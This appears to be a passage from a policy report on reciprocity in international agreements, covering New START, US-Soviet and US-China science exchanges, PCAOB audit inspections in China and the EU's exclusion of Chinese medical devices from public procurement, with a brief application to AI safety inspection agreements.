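One of the United States' two stated aims was to bring Russia back into compliance, and the countermeasures failed to do this. A State Department official said that in talks a week before the June measures, Russia "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. Russia never resumed inspections or data exchanges.

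The other aim was to stop Russia benefiting from a treaty it would not carry out. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the June measures would uphold "the principle of reciprocity". The United States gained a little here, because Russia no longer received updates on where American missiles were or whether they were in service, though the United States published its overall totals in May 2023. But Russia suspended the treaty knowing that the United States might respond in kind, so it had presumably already accepted this loss. In the repeated game, retaliation deters a state only if it cares about losing cooperation, and Russia evidently cared less than American officials had hoped.

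The United States lost little by withholding data, since Russia had already stopped sending its own. Doing so may have shown other governments that they cannot expect to receive information if they stop supplying it, although nobody can measure that effect. The best argument for the measures is probably that a president who kept sending Russia nuclear data in return for nothing would have found it harder to defend the next treaty in the Senate.

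Both sides kept taking the steps that benefited them even without inspections, such as notifying each other of missile launches. A launch notice makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack, so each country has its own reason to send one. The 1988 agreement on launches was also separate from New START, so neither government had to stop using it when the treaty broke down.

### Since the treaty expired

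In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections. Donald Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On 5 February 2026 Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. Axios reported that the two sides had discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

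The Russian Foreign Ministry declared that neither country had any remaining obligations under New START. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would still observe the limits, but only as long as the United States did, a reciprocity condition that the two countries had no agreed way to check. American officials wanted future limits to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China responded that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first.

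By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and laid out no steps towards limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient" and noted that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

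The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement at the summit may mark a change, because it did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. But Trump had told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own.

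## Scientific exchange agreements: Soviet quotas and Chinese data

Scientific exchange is harder to balance than nuclear arms under New START, where the two sides could agree on what to count. Two visits of the same length may teach the visitors very different amounts. American agreements with the Soviet Union in 1958 and 1959 led to exchanges of equal numbers of scientists for equal lengths of time. The 1979 American agreement with China instead promised reciprocity as a general principle and set no numbers. After American complaints about access to Chinese data, the two governments added terms on data in December 2024. Those terms have had little chance to work, because American agencies have since closed databases and research funding to Chinese partners, while Chinese limits on outgoing data remain.

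### Equal numbers of visitors

On 27 January 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a general agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges, known as the Lacy-Zarubin agreement after its two negotiators. At Soviet request, it included a clause that let the two countries' academies of sciences arrange their own exchange. The academies signed their agreement on 9 July 1959, and the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reprints the text.

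Each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to give lectures and see current research. Other scientists would go on one-month study visits or stay for up to a year. At least three months ahead, the sending academy had to describe the scientists and their interests, and list the institutions they hoped to visit. The host academy could veto both the visitors and the places they would go. The sender paid salaries and the international fare. The host paid for lodging, medical care, travel inside the country and laboratory materials, so equal numbers of visitors kept the two academies' costs roughly equal.

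Appendices to the agreement listed the visits that each academy wanted.

| | Soviet scientists visiting the United States | American scientists visiting the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| One-month study visits | 18 person-months | 17 person-months |
| Research stays of five or six months | 32 person-months | 32 person-months |
| Some fields that only this side requested | Automatic control, information theory, gas dynamics, metallurgy | Celestial mechanics, lake biology, weather prediction, conditioned reflexes in primates |

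The totals match almost exactly, but the subjects differ. Of the 14 fields on each list of short visits, six appear on both, including the biochemistry of cancer and the control of influenza. Otherwise, the Soviet academy leaned towards engineering with industrial and sometimes military uses, while the American academy mostly chose natural science. This does not prove that the Soviet Union gained more, since each academy presumably asked for what it most lacked, but it does mean that counting months could not settle whether the exchange was fair.

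Many American scientists had hoped that the academies would be free of government interference. According to the National Academies' history of the programme, *U.S.–Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation*, both governments monitored the visits and could block them by refusing visas. In the wider exchange programme, Moscow wanted contacts in technology, while Washington wanted to expose Soviet citizens to American culture and information. The quotas were equal, but American officials often withheld approval for technology visits until the Soviets made concessions on culture.

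In the mid-1970s the academies exchanged 167 person-months a year in each direction. By the early 1980s this had fallen to 50, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for the American side, had cut its budget. The separate university exchanges grew slowly. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976) reports that the number of young scholars peaked in 1963–64 and did not reach that level again until 1974–75. Part of the reason may be that an equal quota can grow only as fast as the more reluctant side allows.

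Politics also affected the exchanges. In the summer of 1960, while a Soviet court was trying the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane, the Soviet government expelled six Western exchange participants and the Soviet Academy postponed American visits. Byrnes found that the number of participants usually followed political events by about two years, and concluded that the exchanges reflected changes in relations more than they caused them. His conclusion weakens any claim that scientific exchange can by itself build enough trust for an arms agreement.

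### Did equal visits bring equal knowledge?

The American academy asked a panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton University to review the programme, and the panel reported in December 1977. After surveying more than 100 American participants, it conceded that the Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them, but it expected the balance to become more equal. It still judged the programme worthwhile, because Americans had gained real scientific benefits and, more importantly, had kept up with Soviet research and widened the international scientific community. The panel was not greatly worried about leaks of sensitive technology, since the programme concentrated on basic research.

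The academy was reviewing its own programme, and people who had enjoyed a research trip were likely to approve of it, so the admission of an imbalance is more convincing than the praise. But the panel's reasoning also shows that an imbalance need not be a reason to stop, because the United States could benefit from the visits even if the Soviet Union benefited more.

American officials increasingly focused on the imbalance instead. They refused some Soviet visitors visas and limited which laboratories others could see. Some American hosts appealed, with little success, arguing that the United States would clearly gain from the visits because their own work was already in print while the Soviet research was largely unknown. Instructions to American negotiators, now in the Reagan Library, stated that the United States was prepared to refuse a new exchanges agreement if it judged the balance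 of benefits inadequate. The Heritage Foundation accepted that visits were useful to American specialists on the Soviet Union, but wanted a committee reporting to Congress to assess the risks of every scientific exchange before it began.

Another panel, led by Dale Corson of Cornell University, examined the leakage problem directly. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (September 1982) found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it directly useful to the military, but that only an insignificant share had come from universities and open scientific communication. The panel's intelligence subgroup had seen little evidence that this route had mattered in the past, though it noted that the Soviet bloc was trying harder to exploit universities. Some Soviet exchange visitors had nonetheless arrived with orders to gather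 information and had strayed outside their agreed fields.

The panel warned that its evidence was incomplete, partly because officials had only recently begun to collect data on leaks. American officials had also been screening visitors throughout, so losses may have been small because openness was safe or because the screening worked. The panel noted that controls could slow American research as well as Soviet spying, and it saw much merit in "security by accomplishment" over "security by secrecy", the idea that a country may be safer if it keeps discovering things quickly than if it guards what it already has.

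### The Sakharov suspension

The academies also had to decide whether to use scientific access as leverage on other issues. In January 1980 the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a critic of its policies and a foreign associate of the American academy, to the city of Gorky. In February the American academy suspended joint workshops, seminars and new projects for six months. It later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

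The suspension was only partial. The academy left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and these continued. It also exempted a new series of closed meetings on arms control, which began in January 1982 and which both academies considered very important.

The suspension did not free Sakharov. By 1985 the academy's leaders had concluded that it had weakened their contacts with Soviet counterparts so much that they had no realistic hope of getting help for persecuted scientists. They resumed broad cooperation that year, while Sakharov was still in exile. The Soviet Academy also had little power over whether he was freed. A scientific body may be able to open its own laboratories to meet a reciprocity condition, but it can rarely make its government free a prisoner.

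### The US-China agreement of 1979

On 31 January 1979, weeks after the United States and China established diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), the agreement based cooperation on "equality, reciprocity, and mutual benefit" and made the results public unless the parties agreed otherwise. About 30 protocols between government agencies and 40 sub-agreements set out the details. The agreement itself required no particular exchange and set no quota, so it was closer to Keohane's diffuse reciprocity than the Soviet arrangement was.

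Without quotas, the exchange could grow large and uneven. In 2023 there were 124,350 Chinese graduate students in the United States, while a reported 469 American students were in China. A one-for-one rule would have prevented almost all of that exchange, including the work Chinese students did in American laboratories.

American critics complained more about information than numbers. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China had withheld influenza strains needed for American vaccines, and that in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement, from which the United States had received no commercial benefit. Supporters replied that the agreement gave Americans access to large groups of research subjects and long-running health studies.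 *Biden administration inks renewed science cooperation deal with China* (Martina and Brunnstrom, 2024) reports that the agreement had also provided Chinese data useful for monitoring earthquakes, weather and influenza.

The agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated, then let it lapse on 27 August 2024. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, reports that they signed a protocol on 13 December renewing it for five years from the date it lapsed. The short extensions allowed American negotiators to press for new terms without immediately ending existing projects.

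### What the 2024 text added and removed

*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy for CSIS, a Washington research institute, quotes and explains the agreement's new text. Each side must use its "best efforts" to let the other's staff and equipment in and out promptly and to provide access to relevant places, institutions, data and materials. Neither side should arbitrarily detain or harass researchers or stop them from leaving the country. An annex calls for transparency and reciprocity in data and gives government agencies a way to exchange data if they choose. According to VOA, either side can cancel a proposed project if the other acts in bad faith.

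The annex is weaker than it sounds because no agency has to use it. A second problem, identified in China IPR's legal commentary *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), is that all cooperation remains subject to each country's laws and regulations. If Chinese law forbids an institute to send records abroad, the institute can refuse without breaking the agreement, and an American agency can do the same under US law. The commentary also describes the lack of a requirement to exchange patent information as regrettable, given the earlier disputes.

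These protections came with much less scope for scientists. The old agreement encouraged cooperation by universities and covered the social sciences and humanities, while the new one covers only work between governments in the hard sciences. A State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave data from earthquake sensors as an example. Lan lists climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air quality among the fields that remain.

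The protocol also excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. American and Chinese descriptions of this exclusion differ slightly. Newsday reports the State Department as saying that the agreement does not facilitate the development of such technologies, whereas Lan writes that it excludes "work on" them. Research into how AI systems fail is not obviously development, so the American wording might leave a little room for sharing AI safety research. But officials who had just negotiated an agreement without AI would be unlikely to approve an AI safety project under it.

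### The data each side withholds

China restricts data and biological samples. Under its Data Security Law of 2021 and related rules, an organisation needs a government security assessment before exporting data that officials class as important. Regulations in force since July 2019 cover human genetic resources, which include samples such as blood and tissue and the information scientists extract from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store this material in China, or take it abroad, on their own. They need a Chinese partner and, for most joint research, official clearance. VOA reported that the renewed agreement did not clarify what protection American researchers would have if they moved Chinese data out of the country.

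The United States was long more open, but in 2025 it imposed restrictions of its own. On 4 April the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access repositories. These hold detailed data on patients and research volunteers, which scientists must apply to use. NIH's notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), cites a Justice Department rule on sensitive personal data, which grew out of a 2024 order by President Biden. The rule took effect on 8 April and prohibits certain data transactions between Americans and the same countries, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025). In October NIH added a ban on sharing human samples, directly or indirectly.

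The April ban covered 21 databases, with information on genetic variation, cancer and brain diseases. The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025) reports that the ban also halted projects that used the databases and included partners in the listed countries. American scientists on those projects therefore lost work too. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the ban affected a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily.

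Suppose an American university and a hospital in Shanghai want to study inherited risk of stomach cancer. The university needs genetic data from the hospital's patients, and the hospital wants to compare its patients with volunteers in an NIH repository. The hospital can no longer use the repository. The university still can, but it needs Chinese clearance to bring the patients' data to the United States. If China refuses, the two datasets can't be combined and neither partner can do the study.

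These American measures do not depend on whether China reciprocates. NIH (2025) said its policy on samples was meant to protect Americans' health data from misuse by foreign adversaries, and the policy treats Cuba and Venezuela the same way as China. An offer by China to open more of its own data would not remove that concern. Access to data became more equal in 2025, but only because Chinese scientists lost access to some of it.

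### Is equal access worth demanding?

The argument for a reciprocity condition on data is that Chinese institutes had little incentive to share their own when they could use American databases regardless. An imbalance may also grow. The Congressional Research Service reports that sceptics warn China could shut Americans out of important fields as its own science improves, as it has done in other sectors. A demand for reciprocity is more likely to succeed while Chinese scientists still want American data.

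The argument against requiring reciprocity is that data from a rival can be valuable even on unfair terms. CSIS credits cooperation between the United States and China with a long study that helped to prevent millions of birth defects, and with influenza monitoring that has improved the seasonal vaccine. If the United States had refused to take part until China gave full access, American patients would have been among those harmed. If a new flu strain is circulating only in China, the United States cannot get samples of it from Canada instead.

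A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose the current, unequal exchange is worth 3 units a year to the United States, equal access would be worth 7, and no exchange is worth 0. If the United States stops sharing until China agrees to equal terms, it gains on average only if the chance that China agrees is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the current exchange is worth 5, the chance must be above 71%. If it is worth 1, a chance of just over 14% is enough. These figures ignore the years of exchange lost before China agrees, which would raise all three thresholds.

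An all-or-nothing refusal therefore makes the most sense where the United States is getting almost nothing, and the least in fields such as influenza and earthquakes. Negotiators can instead ask for better access while continuing to exchange, as the United States did between August 2023 and August 2024. This produced only a voluntary annex, but it sacrificed less science than a refusal would have.

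The evidence that restrictions have harmed American research is suggestive but indirect. Chinese scientists became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American scientists in 2015. CSIS reports that joint publications have fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign of investigations into economic espionage and researchers' ties to China. American scientists did not replace the lost partnerships with ones elsewhere, and several studies found a fall in American scientific productivity. But these studies measured the effects of investigations and worsening relations, not of a demand for equal data. They show that cutting ties harms research, which matters if such a demand fails and the two sides cut ties as a result.

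### Implementation up to late 2026

The State Department published the new text in April 2025. That month, China IPR noted press reports that the department planned to close the office responsible for such agreements. CSIS judged that cooperation between the two governments remained highly constrained and was unlikely to change soon. There is little public evidence that agencies have used the data annex. Several American decisions have since made joint research harder.

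On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed to rewrite the rules for all federal grants. According to the law firm Dorsey, the draft would extend the Wolf Amendment to every federal award. Since 2011 the amendment has barred the use of NASA money for bilateral work with China. Almost half a million people and organisations sent comments on the proposal. *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Washington Post analysis of 50,000 comments, about 88% of which were negative. One physicist who had worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson objected that large experiments would continue without American leadership (Song, 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*).

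Other agencies acted without waiting for the rule. Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026) reports that in July the NSF replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on projects with flagged Chinese institutions and their employees. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a summary by an association of environmental journalists, says the policy covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. Later that month the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions engaged in "problematic activities", which now has 130 names, 88 of them Chinese. The additions included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect its institutions, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), but did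 not specify any.

Dang (2026) reported in *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* that China and the EU were still working together under a 2025 to 2027 research agreement on climate and agriculture. If Chinese scientists can find European partners for the same work, the United States gains less leverage over Chinese data by threatening to withdraw.

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September and agreed to build relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The outcomes listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include tariff cuts and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but not the science agreement or research data.

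Congress has only delayed the grants rule. A stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September blocks the budget office from completing it until 11 December 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law*, 2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* asked members to press for an extension. It reported that the NSF had dropped the parts of its draft funding guidance that rested solely on the proposal, but that other agencies were still writing parts of the rule into their policies.

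## Market access as the price: company audits and public procurement

The United States has obtained little Chinese data by threatening to withdraw from scientific cooperation. Western governments have also tried bargaining with access to their markets, where Chinese companies lose investors or customers if China refuses. From 2020 the United States let Chinese companies trade in New York only if it could inspect their auditors, and China agreed to the inspections in 2022. In June 2025 the European Union excluded Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices, hoping China would open its own market for those contracts. China responded with a matching exclusion, and in October 2026 the two sides agreed only to keep talking.

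The American condition offered share trading in return for audit access, while the European condition required both sides to offer the same concession, access to public contracts.

### Why China kept American inspectors out

Every company whose shares trade in the United States must hire an outside firm to audit its accounts. Since 2002, when Congress responded to the fraud at the energy company Enron, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those firms. Its staff pick some of a firm's recent audits, question the people who did them, and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked and found. The inspectors are judging the auditor, not the company, but the papers may include the company's contracts and customer lists and describe its dealings with its government.

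Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022), a law firm's note, describes a stand-off of more than a decade over inspections of Chinese auditors. China objected on grounds of sovereignty and secrecy. Under rules from 2009, the working papers of companies listed abroad had to stay in China, and Chinese regulators were to lead any inspection there. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and companies from handing over documents without official approval.

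This was a fairly mild case of the transparency-security trade-off. An inspector wants to know whether the auditor confirmed a bank balance and doesn't need an oil company's reserves or an app's user records, but the same file can contain all of these.

Pressure in Congress grew after April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed about $310 million in invented sales. The Senate passed a bill the next month without opposition. Inspections might not have caught the fraud, because the PCAOB reviews only a sample of audits, but the scandal made it hard to defend an exemption for one country.

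### A deadline written into law

The bill became the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. It works in three steps. The first appears in a PCAOB notice reproduced by Justia (2021).

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government's position prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating the audit firms in that country.
2. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, identifies the companies that use those firms.
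3. If this happens three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in those companies' shares. Congress later cut the three years to two.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. When the SEC began naming companies in March 2022, Chinese shares in New York fell sharply, and a senior Chinese government committee promised to support listings abroad. In April the China Securities Regulatory Commission proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials must lead inspections. According to Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* (2022), about 200 companies, including the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com, faced removal from New York exchanges.

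The shorter, two-year deadline would have brought the first trading bans forward from 2024 to 2023. The Senate had approved it in 2021, so Chinese negotiators knew it might come. But Congress did not finish passing it until late December 2022, after the PCAOB had announced that it had access, so it could have influenced the 2022 agreement only as a prospect. Its main effect is that China would now have less time to restore access if the agreement broke down.

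### The agreement of August 2022

The PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry on 26 August 2022. Vedder Price's *PCAOB issues new HFCA Act determination report* says the agreement gave the PCAOB sole choice of which firms to review, access to complete working papers, and the right to interview audit staff and take testimony directly. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, promised "no loopholes and no exceptions", as Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* reported.

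When it announced the deal, the Chinese regulator, by contrast, stressed that the terms bound both sides equally and that each could inspect relevant firms in the other's territory. American inspectors would receive documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews, and the two sides would discuss inspection plans in advance. The equal right of inspection was of little practical use to China because hardly any American companies sold shares on its exchanges, but it allowed Chinese officials to present the agreement as reciprocal rather than as a surrender to an American law.

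The safeguards for Chinese data resembled managed access. For some sensitive items, such as personal information, inspectors could view the full record but not keep a copy. The papers passed through a Chinese agency, so officials could see what was leaving their control, but the agreement gave them no right to remove pages.

China also reduced the number of sensitive files that would be open to inspection. Two weeks before the signing, five state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. After a company leaves, the PCAOB eventually has no reason to inspect its audits. A condition on market access thus lets the target withdraw its most secret organisations from the market and accept inspection of the rest, an option that weapons treaties rarely offer.

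### Testing the access

To test whether the agreement gave it access in practice, the PCAOB sent staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, from September to November 2022, to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, reported that the board had chosen the firms at its sole discretion. The board examined four audits at each firm and reported that the audits it chose included those of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

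On 15 December the board announced that it had complete access and withdrew its earlier findings. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credited the Act with supplying the leverage. But SEC chair Gary Gensler warned that the finding covered only access, and only for 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). CCH, a publisher of legal guides, notes that the board reassesses its access every year.

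The PCAOB therefore judged whether China had kept its promise to the PCAOB. The SEC appoints and oversees the board's members, and the Act gave China no neutral body to appeal to. However, the board judged the access against three conditions it had published beforehand. Members of Congress who distrusted China were also watching, so a lenient verdict would have been politically damaging.

The first inspection reports came out on 10 May 2023. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency here means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected for 2022, about 40% of the audits reviewed had such deficiencies.

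The sample was tiny and inspectors favour risky audits, so seven out of eight is not a reliable rate for Chinese auditing. Williams called the results unacceptable but said that first inspections in other countries had often gone similarly. The reports are more useful as evidence about access. If officials had let inspectors see only carefully prepared files, the results would probably have been better, although officials could have removed secrets from the files without correcting poor audit work.

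The PCAOB also used its power to investigate. In November 2023 it fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

### Audit access in 2026

In February 2026 the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that incoming PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) reports that Atkins called the oversight of Chinese auditors "one of the main issues" for the board. The two governments describe the 2022 agreement differently, which leaves room for such a dispute. If Chinese officials learn the inspection plan in advance and handle the documents first, Americans may wonder whether anything is missing, even when the files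 look complete.

The inspections were nonetheless continuing that autumn. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access. The American threat still backs the agreement, since a new finding that access was incomplete would start the two-year clock.

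### The European procurement instrument

The EU adopted its International Procurement Instrument in June 2022 to deal with countries whose companies won European public contracts while their public buyers shut out European companies. The European Commission first investigates and consults the other country's government. It can then order European public buyers to mark down or exclude bids from that country.

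According to the Portuguese trade agency AICEP's *EC restrict Chinese participation in medical devices procurement* (2025), the Commission's position is that the EU has no binding procurement commitments to China. On that view, the exclusion withdrew access the EU had granted voluntarily and breached no obligation, so it was not a countermeasure in the legal sense. The United States similarly regards a listing in New York as a privilege.

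The Commission opened its first investigation under the instrument in April 2024, into medical devices. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1197* (2025) reports that Chinese public buyers had to choose a domestic device whenever a reasonable one was available, and needed burdensome approvals to buy an imported one. Official instructions called for the complete exclusion of imports in 137 categories. County hospitals were told to buy 70% of their high-end devices from domestic production by 2025 and 95% by 2030. China also bought devices in bulk through tenders that, in the Commission's view, drove prices below what a company without state support could sustain.

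In a sample of Chinese tenders, 87% excluded or discriminated against imported devices. That figure includes implicit restrictions, so it depends partly on the Commission's judgement of what counts as discrimination. But the purchasing targets were explicit, and they are also evidence of discrimination against imports.

China did not answer the Commission's questionnaire and proposed no specific remedy during three days of consultations in Beijing in July 2024. Lithuania's Public Procurement Office (2025) reports that the Commission kept raising the issue after the investigation began and still received no specific commitments.

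The exclusion took effect on 30 June 2025 and bars Chinese bidders from medical device contracts worth €5 million or more. Other companies can win these contracts, but Chinese devices may make up no more than half of the contract's value. According to Chambers' *Measures imposed by the EU*, a guide for lawyers, winning bidders must be able to prove that they have kept to this limit, and face a penalty if they have not. Buyers may ignore the exclusion if only Chinese bidders can meet their needs. Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *EU to restrict access for Chinese medical device suppliers to public procurement* (2025) gives the term as five years, with a possible extension of five more.

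The €5 million threshold leaves out about 96% of European medical device tenders, but the remaining 4% account for about 59% of the money.

### China's reply and the talks of 2026

In July 2025 China excluded EU companies from government contracts for medical devices above 45 million yuan, a threshold close to the European one. The rule also copied the 50% limit, applying it to European devices offered by other foreign bidders. China Economic Review's *China, EU deadlocked on medical devices, hybrid cars* (2026) notes that the exclusion covered only companies without operations in China. A European manufacturer could keep bidding if it produced there, so the retaliation advanced the policy the EU was trying to end, which was China's use of purchasing rules to encourage local production.

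More than a year later, in September 2026, the same publication described the two sides as "deadlocked" on medical devices, citing a source quoted by the South China Morning Post. Ministers met in Beijing on 8 and 9 October. In a joint statement, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026), they promised more dialogue on access to each other's medical device markets. The EU welcomed Chinese efforts to import more European devices, including an event to introduce buyers to sellers, which Global Times' *China, EU reach 16-point consensus on areas including trade, investment, export controls* (2026) calls a procurement matchmaking event. The event may help some European companies find customers, but it does not change the purchasing rules.

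### Why the two conditions ended differently

| | Company audits | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What the condition put at risk | Trading in the shares of about 200 companies | €1–1.2 billion of Chinese exports a year |
| Deadline | Trading ban after three years, later two | None; the exclusion began at once |
| Demand | Complete access to auditors' papers and staff | An end to preferences for domestic devices across China |
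| Judge of compliance | PCAOB | European Commission |
| Retaliation in kind | Hardly possible | Matching exclusion the next month |
| Result by October 2026 | Inspections continuing | More dialogue |

Most of these differences favoured the American condition, so two cases cannot show which was decisive. The table also leaves out that China faced a different opponent in each case, the United States in one and the EU in the other, and that its bargaining position changed between 2022 and 2025. At the October 2026 meeting, the EU was also seeking export licences for Chinese rare earths, metals that its industries need, which gave China leverage unrelated to medical devices. The evidence can still count against some explanations.

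The EU imported about €6.2 billion of Chinese medical devices in 2023. Public buyers account for 50% to 70% of the European market, contracts above the threshold make up 59% of public spending, and other bidders can still use Chinese devices for up to half of a contract. Multiplying the import total by these shares gives a loss of roughly €0.9 billion to €1.3 billion a year, close to the Commission's estimate of €1 billion to €1.2 billion.

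The Commission valued the Chinese public market for medical devices at about €128 billion a year. If opening that market moved 1% of sales from Chinese to European manufacturers, the Chinese companies would lose €1.28 billion a year, more than the European exclusion costs them. On these figures, China had little reason to open it. Chinese hospitals might gain from a wider choice, but the officials who set the purchasing targets wanted a domestic industry.

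The Commission could hardly have gone further, because the instrument requires a proportionate response and this was the most comprehensive measure it permits for the sector. American law had no such limit, so a company could lose its whole American listing because its government refused to let inspectors see its auditor's papers. That made the threat unfair to companies that had no say in the decision, but also far more powerful. The threat was still smaller than it looked, since large companies could move their main listing to Hong Kong, as Alibaba was already preparing to do in the summer of 2022.

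A credible deadline probably helped too. Chinese companies and officials could work out when the trading ban would start, and the law left the SEC little discretion to postpone it. China made its concessions before any ban began. The European investigation also gave China warning, since it opened about 14 months before the exclusion, but China made no offer. It may have doubted that the EU would act, because the instrument had never been used before. Once the exclusion began, the EU could only promise to lift it, and Chinese companies were already adjusting to the loss.

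The two demands differed even more than the deadlines. The PCAOB could test its access by requesting a file and seeing whether it arrived, and nine weeks were enough for a first verdict. China could satisfy the PCAOB's demand by changing how a few regulators and accounting firms behaved. The EU asked China to change how public hospitals throughout the country spent their money and to give up targets in its national industrial strategy. No arrangement like view-only files could have protected China's interest in favoring domestic products, because the EU objected to that preference.

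An AI agreement would fare better with a demand for inspection than with a demand that a rival stop favouring its own AI industry, which would be much more like the dispute over medical devices. A government might let a foreign AI company sell to its public agencies only if inspectors could check that the company had run the safety evaluations it reported. The inspectors would need to read test records and question staff, but not to copy the model weights. The same would apply if a government offered AI chips in return for access.

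Neither case had an independent judge, so independent judgement does not explain the difference. The PCAOB itself decided whether it had received access, and the Commission investigated China, judged it and chose the penalty. The PCAOB had an easier question to answer. An independent judge might still matter in a dispute where the evidence is less clear. The evidence may become less clear if the American suspicions of 2026 lead to an accusation.

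China's ability to retaliate in kind certainly affected the European case, since China matched the exclusion almost term for term. It could not do the same in the American case, because so few American companies were listed on its stock exchanges. But in 2022 China had other ways to hurt American companies, such as restricting their sales in China, and it still chose to settle. This suggests the modest demands of compliance mattered at least as much as the lack of an equivalent target.

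A separate dispute between China and the EU offers a little more evidence that a threat works better before a government carries it out. In September 2026 the EU was planning import restrictions on Chinese plug-in hybrid cars, and at the October meeting the two sides announced an understanding on the subject. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *China dismisses claims of EU pressure yielding results in hybrid vehicle talks* (2026), called the understanding "reciprocal and mutually beneficial" and denied that pressure had produced it, though a government that had yielded would probably say the same.

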